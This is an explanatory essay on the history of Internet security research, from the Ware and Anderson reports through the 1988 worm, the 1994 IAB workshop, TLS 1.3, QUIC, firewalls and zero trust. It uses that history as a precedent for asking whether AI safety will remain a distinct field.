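# Does safety research keep its own subject once a technology is everywhere? Internet security as a precedent for AI safety

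## What did Internet security research study before everyone was online?

Internet security is the protection of networked computers, and the messages sent between them, against people who try to read, alter or block them. Research on it took shape between the late 1960s and the early 1990s, when few people outside universities and the armed forces had used a computer network. As networking became part of nearly all computing, ordinary engineers took over some of the field's problems, specialists kept others, and the field grew and changed its name to cybersecurity. AI is now spreading in a similar way, which raises the question of whether AI safety will keep a subject of its own once AI is everywhere or become part of ordinary engineering.

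Whether a field keeps its subject once a technology is everywhere depends partly on what kind of thing it studies. Railway engineers study a technology. Reliability engineers study a property, whether a thing goes on working, in pumps and software alike. Fraud investigators study an opponent, and metallurgists who work on fatigue study a failure process, the slow growth of cracks. When a technology spreads into everything, a field that studies the technology may no longer have a clear boundary, while a field that studies a property or an opponent has more places to study it. Conferences, degree programmes and funding can also keep people under one name after they stop studying the same thing, so the survival of a field's name is only weak evidence that its subject has survived.

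As a technology spreads, it also becomes infrastructure. In *Trusting Infrastructure*, a history of the teams that respond to computer break-ins, Slayton and Clarke (2020) use the word for a system that its users take for granted while its maintainers work on it every day. Similarly, a specialist research problem can become a routine part of engineering, a process called absorption. An absorbed problem may look from outside as if it had gone away.

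AI safety is research meant to prevent harm from AI systems, though people disagree about how much the term covers. AI security means protecting AI systems and people from deliberate attack and misuse. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time.

### Packets, names and standards

The Internet moves data in packets. The sending computer splits a message into these small units and marks each with its destination address, and the receiving computer reassembles the message. The auditing office of the US Congress explained to legislators that the method's appeal was economy, because many users can share one line (GAO 1989). Machines called routers, which sit between the two computers, read the address on each packet and pass the packet to a neighbour closer to the destination. No router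 needs a map of the whole network, because neighbouring routers exchange information about which addresses they can reach. A router that sends out false information can therefore draw traffic to itself, and any machine on the path can copy the packets it handles.

A protocol is an agreed set of rules by which computers exchange messages. ARPANET, the experimental network that the US Defense Department started in 1969, could not at first connect to other networks, so researchers at DARPA, the department's research agency, developed a pair of protocols called TCP/IP (National Security Archive, 2019). The Internet Protocol (IP) governs addresses and forwarding. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) lets the computers at either end detect lost packets and resend them. The Domain Name System (DNS), a directory spread over many machines, turns a name such as example.org into the numerical address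 that routers use. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a volunteer body, writes most of the standards for such protocols and publishes them in a numbered series called Requests for Comments (RFCs). The series also includes documents that set no standard. Two of these, an account of a computer worm and a workshop report, are the most useful records of early Internet security.

Computer security usually means three properties. Confidentiality means that only the intended people can read the data, integrity means that nobody has altered it without permission, and availability means that the system works when its users need it. The Hoover Institution points out that cryptography cannot guarantee these properties on its own. For example, a router cannot read an encrypted packet, but it can still discard it. Much of the early work also concerned authentication, which means checking that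 users are who they claim to be and that messages come from their apparent senders.

### Shared computers and the malicious user

The field's founding documents are mostly about shared computers and hardly about networks. Computers in the 1960s were so expensive that many people shared one, each at a separate terminal, while the machine switched rapidly between their programs. On a US military computer, an officer cleared for secret files and a contractor with no clearance might have programs running in the same memory. In October 1967 DARPA, then called ARPA, organised a task force under Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation to recommend safeguards. The task force's report, the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), is usually called the Ware report. It was confidential at first, and RAND reissued it for the public only in October 1979.

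Ware's group sorted the dangers into accidental disclosure, deliberate penetration and physical attack. Accidental disclosure could happen when a hardware fault gave one user's data to another. Penetration could be passive, such as tapping a communication line, or active, such as a programmer leaving a "trap-door", a hidden entry that bypasses the access checks. The group concluded that existing technology could secure a closed environment, in which cleared users work at guarded terminals over protected lines, but not an open one. The open environment had uncleared users, unguarded terminals and unprotected lines, much like the public Internet.

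The group was also unusually clear that its subject was security, not the shared computers that had prompted the study. The members wrote that "we are really dealing not with system configurations but with security" and called the new machines a catalyst. They expected from the beginning that the issue would outgrow the Defense Department and that the computer industry would eventually have to supply the safeguards itself.

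Two years later, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the findings of a panel working for the US Air Force. The findings centred on the "malicious user", someone with a legitimate account who writes programs to seize control of the machine. Guards and locked doors could not stop such a user, who already had access. Manufacturers had assumed a friendly environment, so the controls in their systems caught little besides mistakes. Anderson saw little chance of securing such a system after it was built; designers had to build security in from the start. "Tiger teams", groups that the authorities set to break into their own systems, had succeeded every time the panel knew of. A failed attempt would have left the system's security unknown, because the team might have missed a hole.

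The panel instead proposed a *reference monitor*, a checkpoint that every program must pass through before touching any data, device or other program. The rules are stored in a table with a row for each subject (a user, or a program acting for one) and a column for each object. If $A[s,o]$ is the set of operations that subject $s$ may perform on object $o$, the monitor allows a request $r$ only when $r \in A[s,o]$. A clerk's row might contain "read" under the payroll file and nothing under the password file.

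The idea is simple, but Anderson's three conditions for it are hard to meet. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, the system must invoke it at every access, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely. Without that analysis and testing, there is no basis for believing that it meets the first two conditions. The panel assessed a commercial operating system of the day, Honeywell's GCOS III, against these conditions. It had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and most of it ran with the memory checks switched off.

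The panel had almost nothing to offer on networks. Every Air Force command that took part in the requirements survey wanted them, and Anderson saw that a hostile user who controlled one computer might compromise all the others, since each trusted its neighbours. The extent of the problem was otherwise unknown, and the panel recommended exploratory research. So by 1972 computer security already had a property and an opponent to study, though it did not yet have the Internet.

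### A network without security, by arrangement

Veterans of ARPANET tend to say it lacked protection because its users were trusted. Alex McKenzie, who worked for the contractor that built the first routers, said in Xconomy's *What ARPANET's History Can Teach Us About Cybersecurity* (2019) that the engineers were mostly dealing with friendly people who were not trying to break anything. They also thought they were building a prototype, and that somebody would later learn from their mistakes and build a replacement. His colleague David Walden told Xconomy that a person who misbehaved at one of the sites would have lost their job. That was a workable deterrent on a network that had 37 nodes in 1973.

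People raised the problem early, so innocence cannot be the whole explanation. Paul Baran of RAND included encryption in his 1964 plan for a national network, according to Keyed In's *Edges and Ends* (2022), a newsletter that summarises work by the historians Quinn DuPont and Bradley Fidler. Baran wanted senders to encrypt everything, sensitive or not, so that a spy could not pick out the valuable messages because they were encrypted. Lawrence Roberts, who led the ARPANET project, sat on Ware's task force. At a seminar at the University of Colorado in January 1972, the computer scientist Peter Denning argued that the network should identify whoever was contacting a computer, much as caller ID does. He told Xconomy that most of the people there opposed the idea because they believed people had a right to be anonymous.

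Fidler (2017) offers a better explanation in *Cybersecurity governance*. The Defense Department ran research on networks and research on network security separately, and restricted the security work to military networks. The absence of protection on the early Internet was therefore "not an oversight, but a necessary compromise". The civilian researchers building ARPANET did not need encryption, which added complexity, so they left it out of the core protocols. The military added its own at the edge of the network, with devices called Private Line Interfaces that encrypted sensitive messages before they entered the shared network and decrypted them on the other side. A central authority distributed the keys. Fidler told Xconomy that work on an encryption system began in 1973 and that it was running by 1976. In 1983 the military took its own computers off ARPANET. Fidler attributes that departure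 to worry about the network's size as a security risk, whereas GAO attributed it to heavy use, and both may be true.

On this account, the knowledge existed, but an administrative boundary kept it from the network that later became public. The military's solution would have been hard to transfer anyway, because the Internet has no central office to issue keys, as an army does. Engineers still hadn't solved this problem when they tried to secure email in the 1990s.

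### The worm of November 1988

By the late 1980s the Internet's friendly community had grown too large to rely on its members' good behavior. According to GAO, a network database listed about 200 host computers in 1982, about 20,000 in early 1987 and more than 60,000 in early 1989. No one managed the Internet as a whole. Its 500 or so networks were run separately, and the universities and agencies that owned the computers were largely responsible for security.

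On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a worm, a program that runs on its own and copies itself from machine to machine. *The Helminthiasis of the Internet* (Reynolds, 1989) describes how it got in. The standard mail program on many Unix computers had a debugging command that let a stranger run code. A second program, which gave out public information about users, set aside a fixed amount of memory for each query. The worm sent a query too long to fit, and the overflow let it run a small program of its own. It also guessed passwords, trying the user's name, the name backwards and a list of 432 words. Once inside, it moved on to neighbouring machines that accepted one another's users without a password.

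The worm reportedly reached up to 6,000 computers, about a tenth of those connected. It destroyed no files, but machines ran so many copies of it that they became very slow. The main losses were computing and staff time, though GAO judged that a few changes to the program could have caused widespread damage. Teams at Berkeley and MIT worked out what the worm did from its machine code, then spread the repairs by email and telephone through what Reynolds calls the "old boy network" of Unix experts. Most sites were clean within two or three days.

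These weaknesses were all in the computers at the ends of the network or in the habits of their owners. The routers and protocols had worked as designed, carrying anything to anyone. Denning believes that a network with caller ID would have stopped many later attacks, and it might have helped investigators here. But the worm also gives reason to doubt this, because it spread by posing as legitimate users on machines that its next victims already trusted. According to *The internet worm*, the attack showed little about closed networks that run critical operations, such as military or banking systems, because it took place in an open network.

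Slayton and Clarke report that DARPA set up the Computer Emergency Response Team Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University on a handshake agreement. The Defense Department announced it on 6 December 1988, the first call came that night, and by the end of the week the centre had four part-time staff, some with no experience of computer security. Their job was to answer the telephone at any hour, find someone who understood the problem and press manufacturers for repairs. Over the following decade this work grew into the profession of incident response. Maintenance had begun to separate from research while the Internet was still a network for researchers. Slayton and Clarke stress that most of the people who did this work were neither the researchers who had developed the Internet nor academics who studied computer security.

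The Internet Activities Board, which oversaw the Internet's technical development, responded with a statement of ethics in January 1989. The board called access to the Internet a privilege and purposeful disruption unethical. It also defended, as a matter of principle, the existing practice of leaving the network's health to its users, and warned that strong security might be extremely expensive and might do harm if it obstructed the free flow of information.

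### The 1994 workshop and its four requirements

Five years later the same board, by then renamed the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), had come to believe that scaling and security were the two most important problem areas for the Internet's architecture. Scaling meant coping with growth, and engineers were already hard at work on a successor to IP with room for more addresses. Security had received less effort, so the board brought about thirty people together at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute on 8–10 February 1994. Braden, Clark and colleagues (1994) published the results as RFC 1636, *Report of IAB Workshop on Security in the Internet Architecture*.

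Most of those present were experts in fields such as routing, mobile computing and real-time communication, and Braden and colleagues state outright that the document was not the output of the "security community". A topic was admissible only if it joined security to at least one of routing, mobility and real-time service. The guest list and this rule suggest that the organisers thought they were studying the technology and saw security as something it lacked, whereas Ware's group had studied security itself, prompted by a machine.

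The engineers were also in the position that Anderson had warned against. Millions of people were using a system whose designers had left security out, and nobody could start again. The workshop concluded that security would have to be added in pieces, because a scheme that required changes to applications, DNS, routers and firewalls all at once would be very hard to deploy. The participants sorted their proposals by how ready they were. One-time passwords could be introduced immediately. An authenticated DNS and authentication for the Web needed new protocols but no research. The participants could imagine solutions for sabotaged routers and for programs that arrive over the network and run on the user's machine, but they had not agreed on the principles.

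Braden and colleagues wrote that "almost everyone agrees that the Internet needs more and better security", but that people meant different things by this. They divided the need into four requirements.

**End-to-end security** protects a message at the sender's and recipient's computers, so that its safety does not depend on the machines in between. If a patient encrypts an email that only the doctor's computer can decrypt, someone who controls a router along the way cannot read the text. The workshop participants thought existing techniques were quite adequate for two-party communication. Encryption would keep the message confidential, and a message digest would protect its integrity. A digest is a short value computed from the text that changes if anyone alters the text.

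The IETF had worked for years on a system called Privacy Enhanced Mail, but hardly anyone used it. The participants suggested several reasons: good software was slow to appear, a patent covered the RSA encryption method, and US export restrictions discouraged vendors. The system also relied on certificates, which are signed statements that a key belongs to a particular person, but there was no organisation to issue them and no directory for looking them up. All of these problems probably played a part, and none was a gap in cryptographic knowledge.

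**End-system security** is the protection of individual computers, which Braden and colleagues called hosts. The 1988 worm, for example, exploited flawed programs and guessable passwords, so encrypting network traffic would not have protected its victims. The remedy was well known but tedious, because somebody had to repair the software on every machine and persuade every user to choose a good password. Organisations with thousands of machines could not keep this up, so many of them set up a perimeter between the internal network and the outside, with a few carefully managed computers, called firewalls, as the only way through. The most emotional question in the community was whether this was a sound defence or an excuse for neglecting the machines inside the perimeter.

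**Secure network infrastructure** covers routers, DNS servers and the messages that control them. For example, an attacker could send a router a false announcement that the best path to a bank's computers runs through the attacker's machine. If that machine discards the packets, customers can't reach the bank, even if the bank's computers are secure and its messages are encrypted. The workshop wanted neighbouring routers to authenticate everything they told one another, and wanted the original source of each piece of routing information authenticated too. Securing the routing protocols seemed to be "a straightforward engineering task", but that forecast has proved wrong. Braden and colleagues noted that DNS was also important but received little attention at the meeting.

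**Secure quality of service** takes more explaining, because most users of today's Internet have never met the thing it was meant to protect.

### What became of secure quality of service

The ordinary Internet does not guarantee delivery. When a line is full, routers delay or discard packets from a telephone call as readily as those from an email, which could have waited. In 1994 engineers were working on extensions that would let a user reserve better treatment, known as quality of service. If a hospital reserves part of a transatlantic link for a live video consultation and a stranger can pass off their own packets as the hospital's, the stranger uses the reserved capacity for free and the video freezes. Secure quality of service meant ensuring that only authorised packets received the better treatment.

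Braden and colleagues proposed a two-stage way to control which traffic gets special handling. During setup, the user presents credentials, and the routers along the path store a description of the traffic that is entitled to special handling. After that, every packet carries a short tag, and each router compares the tag with its stored description. Workshop participants thought setup would take a lot of engineering but no new security techniques. The tags were harder because a router had to verify very quickly that a tag was genuine, and many routers on the path might have to make the same check.

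The workshop participants considered three ways for routers to authenticate packets. With a digital signature, the sender marks each packet using a private key, so routers can verify the mark but can't forge it. The signature methods of 1994, however, were too slow for anything except spot checks. A faster method, called sealing, mixes a shared secret into a digest of the packet. Any router that can check a seal can also forge one, because it must know the secret. The fastest method was a temporary password written unencrypted in the packet, which anyone who saw a single packet could copy. Because the faster methods gave less protection, the participants could only suggest that routers check a sample of packets, or inspect them after sending them on.

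The problem then faded from the public Internet without being solved, because there were no reservations to steal. The IETF standardised a reservation protocol, RSVP, in 1997, but providers never offered users reservations that held from end to end across the public Internet. The causes were probably as much economic as technical. Every router on the path had to store each reservation, and the large routers at the core carried far too many separate connections for that. The path usually crossed several companies' networks, so each company would have had to honour reservations sold by another, and they never settled who would pay whom. Meanwhile capacity became cheap, and programmers learned to work without guarantees. Video players store some seconds in advance and lower the picture quality when the line is slow, and large video services keep copies of their films close to viewers.

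Research on secure quality of service ended because the design it assumed never came about, not because engineers absorbed it into routine practice. It had been a poor candidate by the workshop's criterion, since it needed hosts, routers and a global system of credentials to change together.

The participants had also wanted to prevent denial of service, in which unauthorised traffic crowds out legitimate traffic. Their analysis implied that an Internet without a setup stage could not be secured against it, and floods of ordinary traffic became one of the Internet's lasting problems. They were less worried about floods of bogus setup requests, which leave so much evidence that they "should not normally be an important threat". Reservations and priority lanes are still used inside networks with a single owner, such as a company's telephone system or a mobile operator's voice service, where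 the owner decides which traffic goes first and outsiders cannot request priority.

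## How were encryption and the network perimeter absorbed into ordinary computing?

Unlike secure quality of service, end-to-end security needed only the two computers exchanging messages, so any two parties could adopt it without waiting for the companies in between. The reasoning behind it dated from 1984, when Saltzer, Reed and Clark proposed a general rule about where in a system to put a function in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*. Encryption was only one of their examples. David Clark later helped write the report of the 1994 workshop.

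### The end-to-end argument

Saltzer and colleagues' main example is moving a file from computer A's disk to computer B's without damage. A's disk may misread the file. A program on either machine may make a mistake while copying it, or the processor or memory may fail briefly. The network may lose, alter or duplicate a packet, and either machine may crash halfway. They preferred a single check at the end to making every step reliable, which would include writing programs without mistakes. A stores a checksum, a short value computed from the contents, with the file. B writes the file to its disk, reads it back, recomputes the checksum and sends the result to A. If the two values differ, the machines start again.

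Even if the network's operator offers perfectly reliable delivery, that removes only one of the five dangers, so the file transfer program still needs its check. At MIT, the gateways joining local networks checked every packet on each hop, so programmers assumed that their data was safe. But nothing protected the data while it was in a gateway's memory, and one faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. This corrupted some of an operating system's source files, and their owners had to compare them by hand with old printed listings.

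Reliability inside the network still matters for speed. If a network loses one packet in a hundred, a file of $n$ packets arrives complete with probability $0.99^n$. For 100 packets that is about 37 per cent, so a program that resends the whole file after each failure will need two or three attempts on average. For 1,000 packets it would need about 23,000 attempts. Repairing some losses inside the network is therefore worthwhile, but only because it saves time.

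Saltzer and colleagues applied the same reasoning to encryption. If the network does the encrypting, users have to trust it with the keys. The data is also readable between the point where it leaves the network and the program that uses it, and that program must still check that the message is authentic. The argument is probably stronger for secrecy than for reliability, since a program can resend a damaged file but can't take back a password that somebody has read. Saltzer and colleagues allowed one exception, which is that an organisation might have its network encrypt everything automatically so that a dishonest user cannot send information out in readable form. The network has to do this because the users' own programs can't be relied on to do it.

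Under the argument, security work fell to the people who wrote the programs and ran the machines at the edges of the network, most of whom were not security specialists. End-to-end encryption could become routine only if somebody packaged it so that these people could use it without understanding it.

### A TLS handshake, step by step

One group at the 1994 workshop wanted to encrypt TCP itself. Braden and colleagues describe how the two computers would swap one-time keys in the messages that open a connection, so nobody would have to issue keys in advance and applications would not have to change. But operating systems would have to change, and the keys might not fit, because TCP left 40 bytes for optional data and a 1,024-bit key takes 128. Neither computer would know whose key it had received. Netscape, which made an early Web browser, instead developed SSL, a layer of encryption between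 the application and TCP that required changes only to browsers and Web servers. Netscape released SSL in 1995, according to *An Analysis of the Transport Layer Security Protocol* (van der Merwe, 2018), and the IETF soon took over the protocol and renamed it Transport Layer Security (TLS).

The IETF published TLS 1.3, the current version, in August 2018 and a lightly revised text in July 2026. The steps below follow the revised text, *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, edited by Rescorla. In this example, a browser connects to bank.example.

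The browser first sends a message called ClientHello. It contains a random number, lists of the TLS versions and ciphers that the browser supports, and a *key share*, which is the browser's half of a Diffie–Hellman key exchange. This method lets two parties agree on a secret while an eavesdropper listens. Both sides know a prime number $p$ and a base $g$. The browser picks a secret number $a$ and sends $g^a \bmod p$, the remainder after dividing $g^a$ by $p$. The server picks a secret $b$ and sends $g^b \bmod p$. Each then raises the number it received to its own secret power, and the results agree:

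$$(g^b)^a \equiv (g^a)^b \pmod p$$

With $p = 23$, $g = 5$, $a = 4$ and $b = 3$, the browser sends 4, the server sends 10, and both compute 18. An eavesdropper who sees 4 and 10 could find the secrets $a$ and $b$ by trial and error, because the numbers are tiny. Real exchanges use numbers hundreds of digits long, or points on elliptic curves, and nobody has published a practical way to recover the secrets from those on an ordinary computer.

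The server replies with a ServerHello, which contains its half of the key exchange and its choice of cipher. Both sides now hold the same secret, and they use keys derived from it to encrypt the rest of the handshake.

At this point the browser has an encrypted connection, but the other end may be an impostor between it and the bank. The server therefore sends a certificate that ties a public key to bank.example and is signed by an organisation called a certificate authority. The browser checks the name, the dates and the signature, which must come from an authority accepted on a list that the browser's maker supplies. Anyone can copy a certificate, so the server also signs the whole handshake up to that point with the matching private key. The signed text includes both key shares, which stops an impostor from reusing an old signature or substituting their own key share.

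Each side then sends a message called Finished, a digest of the handshake that only someone with the new keys could compute. If an attacker has altered the handshake, for example by deleting the stronger ciphers from the browser's list, the digests do not match and the connection closes. Otherwise both sides derive session keys to encrypt the data and detect changes to it. Because the secrets $a$ and $b$ are temporary, someone who records the traffic today and steals the bank's private key next year still can't read it. Cryptographers call this forward secrecy. Earlier versions of TLS also allowed key exchanges without it, which TLS 1.3 dropped.

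Rescorla states that the channel should stay secure even if an attacker completely controls the network. This requirement applies the end-to-end argument in a specification. Such an attacker can still see how much data passes and interrupt the connection.

### Breaking the protocol before its release

Earlier versions of TLS followed a cycle that van der Merwe calls design, release, break, patch. The IETF published a version, researchers found attacks, and the working group fixed the flaws in an update or the next version. The fixes often came late. The cipher RC4 had known weaknesses for more than 15 years, but it was removed only once the attacks had become a practical threat. In van der Merwe's view, the people who built and ran TLS seemed to need a working attack before they would act. Researchers also got the most credit for attacks on software that millions of people already used.

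When work on TLS 1.3 began in 2014, the group designing it invited researchers to attack the drafts. The design went through 28 drafts before it was final, according to *It Takes a Village* (2025), a paper on the formal specification of protocols. The paper presents TLS as one of the success stories of formal analysis.

Some of the research changed the design. From the seventh draft onwards, the core of the handshake drew heavily on OPTLS, a protocol that the cryptographers Krawczyk and Wee had deliberately made simple and modular. OPTLS relied on every server having a long-term Diffie–Hellman key backed by a certificate, but such certificates are rare. A server could have used its ordinary signing key to certify a long-term Diffie–Hellman key. But then an attacker who gained access to the signing key just once could have certified their own key and impersonated the server for a long time.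 The group therefore decided that every server, including the bank's, must sign something specific to each connection, although this takes computing time.

Cremers and colleagues, including van der Merwe, checked the tenth draft with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol or proves that there are none. Tamarin assumes that the ciphers are perfect and that the attacker controls the network, and it covers any number of simultaneous connections. The draft passed, but the researchers also modelled a feature they expected the group to add, which would let a client prove its identity after the handshake, and found that an attacker could impersonate the client. The eleventh draft introduced the feature with this flaw already fixed. Another team analysed the tenth draft by a different method and did not report the problem, presumably because the draft did not yet officially include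 the feature.

Van der Merwe took part in this work and has an interest in its reputation. But researchers found the flaw before release and users never had to patch it, which is good evidence that the new order helped. Software that implements a carefully analysed protocol can still be unsafe. In 2014 a missing length check in OpenSSL, a widely used TLS library, let strangers read passwords and private keys from servers' memory. No analysis of the protocol would have revealed the mistake, although a safer programming language would probably have prevented it.

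### Encryption with no off switch

Encryption is still an addition to TCP, since a programmer can open a TCP connection without TLS. Even with TLS, machines along the path can read and alter TCP's control information, such as the acknowledgements that data has arrived.

QUIC, a newer alternative to TCP that began at Google, removes this choice. The IETF published it in May 2021 as RFC 9000 and RFC 9001. *QUIC* (Iyengar and Thomson, 2021) describes a single handshake that sets up both the connection and its encryption. The protocol authenticates the whole of each packet and encrypts as much of it as is practical. *Using TLS to Secure QUIC* (Thomson and Turner, 2021) specifies how the TLS handshake fits inside. TLS supplies the keys and QUIC encrypts its own packets with them, so there is no separate encryption layer to leave out. The first packets are encrypted too, but any observer can work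 out their keys, because these packets carry the start of the handshake, before the two sides share a secret.

QUIC has no unencrypted version, but some networks block it. Kühlewind and Trammell (2022), in *Applicability of the QUIC Transport Protocol*, cite measurements in which 3 to 5 per cent of networks blocked all traffic of the type that carries QUIC. A browser on such a network falls back to TLS over TCP. If that also fails, Kühlewind and Trammell recommend that the application give up and tell the user that secure communication is unavailable. By contrast, the 1994 proposal for encrypted TCP included a "loose" setting that would have continued without encryption if the other computer didn't support it, which made sense when almost no computers did.

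The one security decision still left to application designers is what data a returning browser can safely send in its first message, before the server has answered. An attacker can copy that message and send it again, which does no harm if it loads a news page but does if it pays a bill. Because the risk depends on what the application does, Kühlewind and Trammell want each application's designers to make that decision.

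### From under half of Web pages to nearly all

Google reported in October 2025 that HTTPS, the encrypted form of the Web's protocol, carried between 30 and 45 per cent of page loads in its Chrome browser in 2015, depending on the operating system. The share rose to between 95 and 99 per cent by about 2020 and then levelled off. These figures leave out the traffic of other programs, but the change is too large for that to matter much.

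The obstacles that had held back encrypted email in 1994 went away one at a time. In 2000 the RSA patent expired and the United States relaxed its export rules. Companies began to sell certificates, but small sites had to pay for them and install them by hand. Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about mass surveillance led the IETF to treat such monitoring as an attack that protocols should resist. From late 2015 Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority, issued free certificates automatically. In 2018 Chrome began to label every unencrypted page "Not secure", which gave site owners a commercial reason to encrypt their sites.

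The workshop had also failed to agree on what name a certificate should contain. Some participants favoured domain names, because everyone understood them and a system for assigning them already existed. Others thought domain names were too weak a basis for security and would cause confusion. The Web adopted domain names. This made automation possible, because a program can test whether someone controls bank.example but not whether they are a reputable bank.

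By 2020 Web encryption was a fully absorbed problem. Someone who rents space for an online shop usually gets a certificate automatically and may never learn that it exists. But when a patient emails a doctor, TLS usually protects the message only on its way to and between the mail companies, which can read it themselves. Services such as Signal and WhatsApp encrypt messages from one phone to the other, but for most of what people do online, the other end of the encrypted connection is a company's server.

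### The dispute about firewalls

Organisations were already using firewalls to meet another of the four requirements, end-system security. Demand for firewalls was strong, and *A Toolkit and Methods for Internet Firewalls* (Ranum and Avolio, 1994) offered companies and agencies a set of parts for building their own.

The firewall's supporters at the workshop liked it because it put an organisation's defences in one place, where a few competent people could manage them. Its critics objected to this concentration, describing the result as "a hard, crunchy outside with a soft chewy center" and pointing out that insiders committed much of the computer crime in companies. The supporters answered that a firewall was an extra safeguard and did not excuse neglecting the machines behind it.

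Braden and colleagues thought that firewalls would generally be unnecessary if organisations could configure all their machines well. An outsider who needs only one way in can attack the machine with the weakest defences. A firewall adds a barrier that the outsider must get past first, but it doesn't stop someone who is already inside. A badly run machine therefore gains a lot from a firewall, while the best-run machine gains almost nothing and becomes harder for legitimate users to reach. In one of the workshop's scenarios, a visitor plugged a laptop into a company's network to read email. The laptop was inside the firewall, so the firewall could not protect the company from it.

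For about ten years, the supporters prevailed in practice. Firewalls became standard in offices and home routers, and in 2004 Microsoft switched one on by default in Windows. Like encryption, firewalls were absorbed into ordinary computing, but this was a different kind of absorption because many experts regarded them as a stopgap.

The two absorbed defences also conflicted. Many companies inspected traffic inside their perimeter by giving monitoring equipment their servers' private keys, which worked as long as connections had no forward secrecy. TLSeminar's *Understanding and Securing TLS* reproduces an objection to removing the older key exchange from TLS 1.3, made by Andrew Kennedy of BITS, the technology policy division of a US financial industry association. The working group removed the key exchange anyway. Companies can still inspect traffic at one end of a connection, or at a proxy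 that both ends accept, but equipment that only listens in the middle can no longer be used to read the contents.

### Zero trust

In 2004 a group of corporate security chiefs founded the Jericho Forum to argue that the perimeter was already failing. Staff took laptops home, suppliers needed access to internal systems, and companies were moving their data to other firms' computers. Each of these arrangements required another exception to the perimeter's defences. The forum called the trend "de-perimeterisation" and urged companies to protect each system and each piece of data directly. In 2010 John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, popularised the name "zero trust" for the similar idea that a request should not be trusted more because it comes from inside the network.

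Google put this into practice after intruders, whom it traced to China, broke into its corporate network in 2009. Its system, BeyondCorp, which Google engineers described in 2014, removed the privileged internal network. Employees reach company applications over the ordinary Internet, through a proxy that checks both the person and the device. In August 2020 NIST, the US standards institute, published a general design as Special Publication 800-207. In this design, a policy decision point decides whether to grant a request, and a policy enforcement point opens or blocks the connection.

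The difference is easiest to see in a single request. Suppose a payroll clerk in a hotel wants to open the company's salary records.

With a network perimeter, the clerk starts a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted tunnel to the company's firewall, and types a password. The firewall gives the laptop an internal address, and the salary application accepts connections from internal addresses, perhaps after another password. But the laptop, and any malicious software on it, can now also contact the engineering servers, the printers and every other machine that accepts internal connections.

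Under zero trust, the request goes over TLS to a proxy in front of the salary application. The clerk signs in with a physical security key, and the laptop presents a certificate. The policy decision point checks whether the clerk works in payroll, whether the company issued the laptop and whether its software is up to date. If these checks pass, the proxy opens a session with the salary application and nothing else. The same checks apply the next day at the clerk's desk in the office, and if the laptop has missed an important update, the proxy refuses the connection there too. Malicious software on the laptop could still read salary records while the clerk is signed in, but it would have no route to the engineering servers.

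Much of zero trust is older than its name. Anderson's reference monitor of 1972 checked every access against a table of permissions. Zero trust keeps that rule, adds conditions about the device and the circumstances, and spreads the monitor across a company's whole network. The 1994 workshop had sketched a firewall that would reject packets from an unknown sender, refer the sender to separate servers for authentication and authorisation, and let the traffic through once they approved. Organisations lacked the ordinary tools to make this bearable: single sign-on, device inventories, certificates for laptops and TLS on every internal connection. Anderson also required the monitor to be small enough to test completely, but a modern sign-on service is too large for that.

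The move from network perimeters to zero trust is incomplete. In January 2022 the White House ordered US federal agencies to meet zero-trust goals by the end of September 2024, and NIST expected most organisations to run zero trust alongside perimeter defences for a long time. Vendors also apply the zero-trust label to products that change very little. Zero trust still uses perimeters, with a small one around each application. So the perimeter's critics in 1994 were right that it left the machines inside poorly protected, and its supporters were right that thousands of badly run machines needed something in front of them.

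### Where the remaining work went

Overseeing certificate authorities is the clearest case of work that stayed with specialists. Browsers accept dozens of these authorities, and by default any of them can issue a certificate for any site. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, issued false certificates for Google and other sites, and somebody used them to spy on Gmail users in Iran. Browser makers stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates, and the company went bankrupt within weeks. Engineers at Google then designed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that anyone can search for false certificates. Small teams at the browser companies decide which authorities to accept and have removed several large ones, though very few of the people who depend on these decisions know about them.

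Attackers target the devices and services at either end of an encrypted connection. TLS protects a message in transit, but malicious software on the recipient's laptop can still read it off the screen. Zero trust adds another valuable target, the service that verifies users' identities. In 2023 intruders used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge proofs of identity and read email at more than twenty organisations, including the US State Department, without having to break the encryption that protected messages in transit.

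Old systems stay in use for decades. The IETF published TLS 1.0 in 1999, and van der Merwe found that servers still widely supported it in 2018. The IETF formally retired it in 2021, but factory controllers and hospital equipment may never receive a newer version.

The cryptography also needs replacing, because a large quantum computer could break Diffie–Hellman, and an eavesdropper can store today's traffic until one exists. The replacement is ML-KEM, and the TLS working group has argued over whether to allow it alone or only in a hybrid with the older exchange. Sardar (2026), in *Extensions to TLS FATT Process*, favours the hybrid, which stays secure unless both methods fail, and estimates that about 25 members opposed the plan for ML-KEM alone. The group now has a standing panel of experts in formal analysis to review such changes, with one assigned to each draft, according to the IETF's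 *TLS FATT* slides. But Sardar complains that members checking a draft may not contact the panel directly, and that few people have the skills, which leaves the world's ordinary encryption dependent on a rather small number of specialists.

These changes largely solved one security problem and relocated the others. In 2010 a free browser add-on called Firesheep let anyone in a café take over the accounts of other people on the same wireless network. Encryption has almost ended that attack, and nobody had to accept a comparable danger in exchange. But while people no longer have to trust the network, they do have to trust certificate authorities, sign-on services and the software on their own machines. Saltzer and colleagues' reasoning implies this, since a secure channel can only deal with threats to the channel.

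Even the confusion that some participants feared in 1994 has occurred. A criminal who registers a name resembling a bank's can get a valid certificate for it within minutes, and by 2023 nearly all fraudulent sites used HTTPS. In a 2021 Google study, only 11 per cent of participants understood what the padlock beside a Web address meant, and Google removed it from Chrome in 2023.

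## Can security be made every designer's job?

TLS spread because specialists built it and everyone else could use it without studying it. But many weaknesses are in the design of individual protocols or programs, and no ready-made layer can remove them. So from the 1990s onwards, several organisations tried to make designers themselves think about attackers.

### Who should do the security work?

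On 3–5 March 1997 the IAB held another security workshop, at Bell Labs in New Jersey. *Report of the IAB Security Architecture Workshop* (Bellovin, 1998, RFC 2316) records that the twenty-four participants agreed that designers had to include security from the beginning. Nearly all of them used encryption to connect to their offices from the meeting room, but few people elsewhere on the Internet used encryption, even when they should have.

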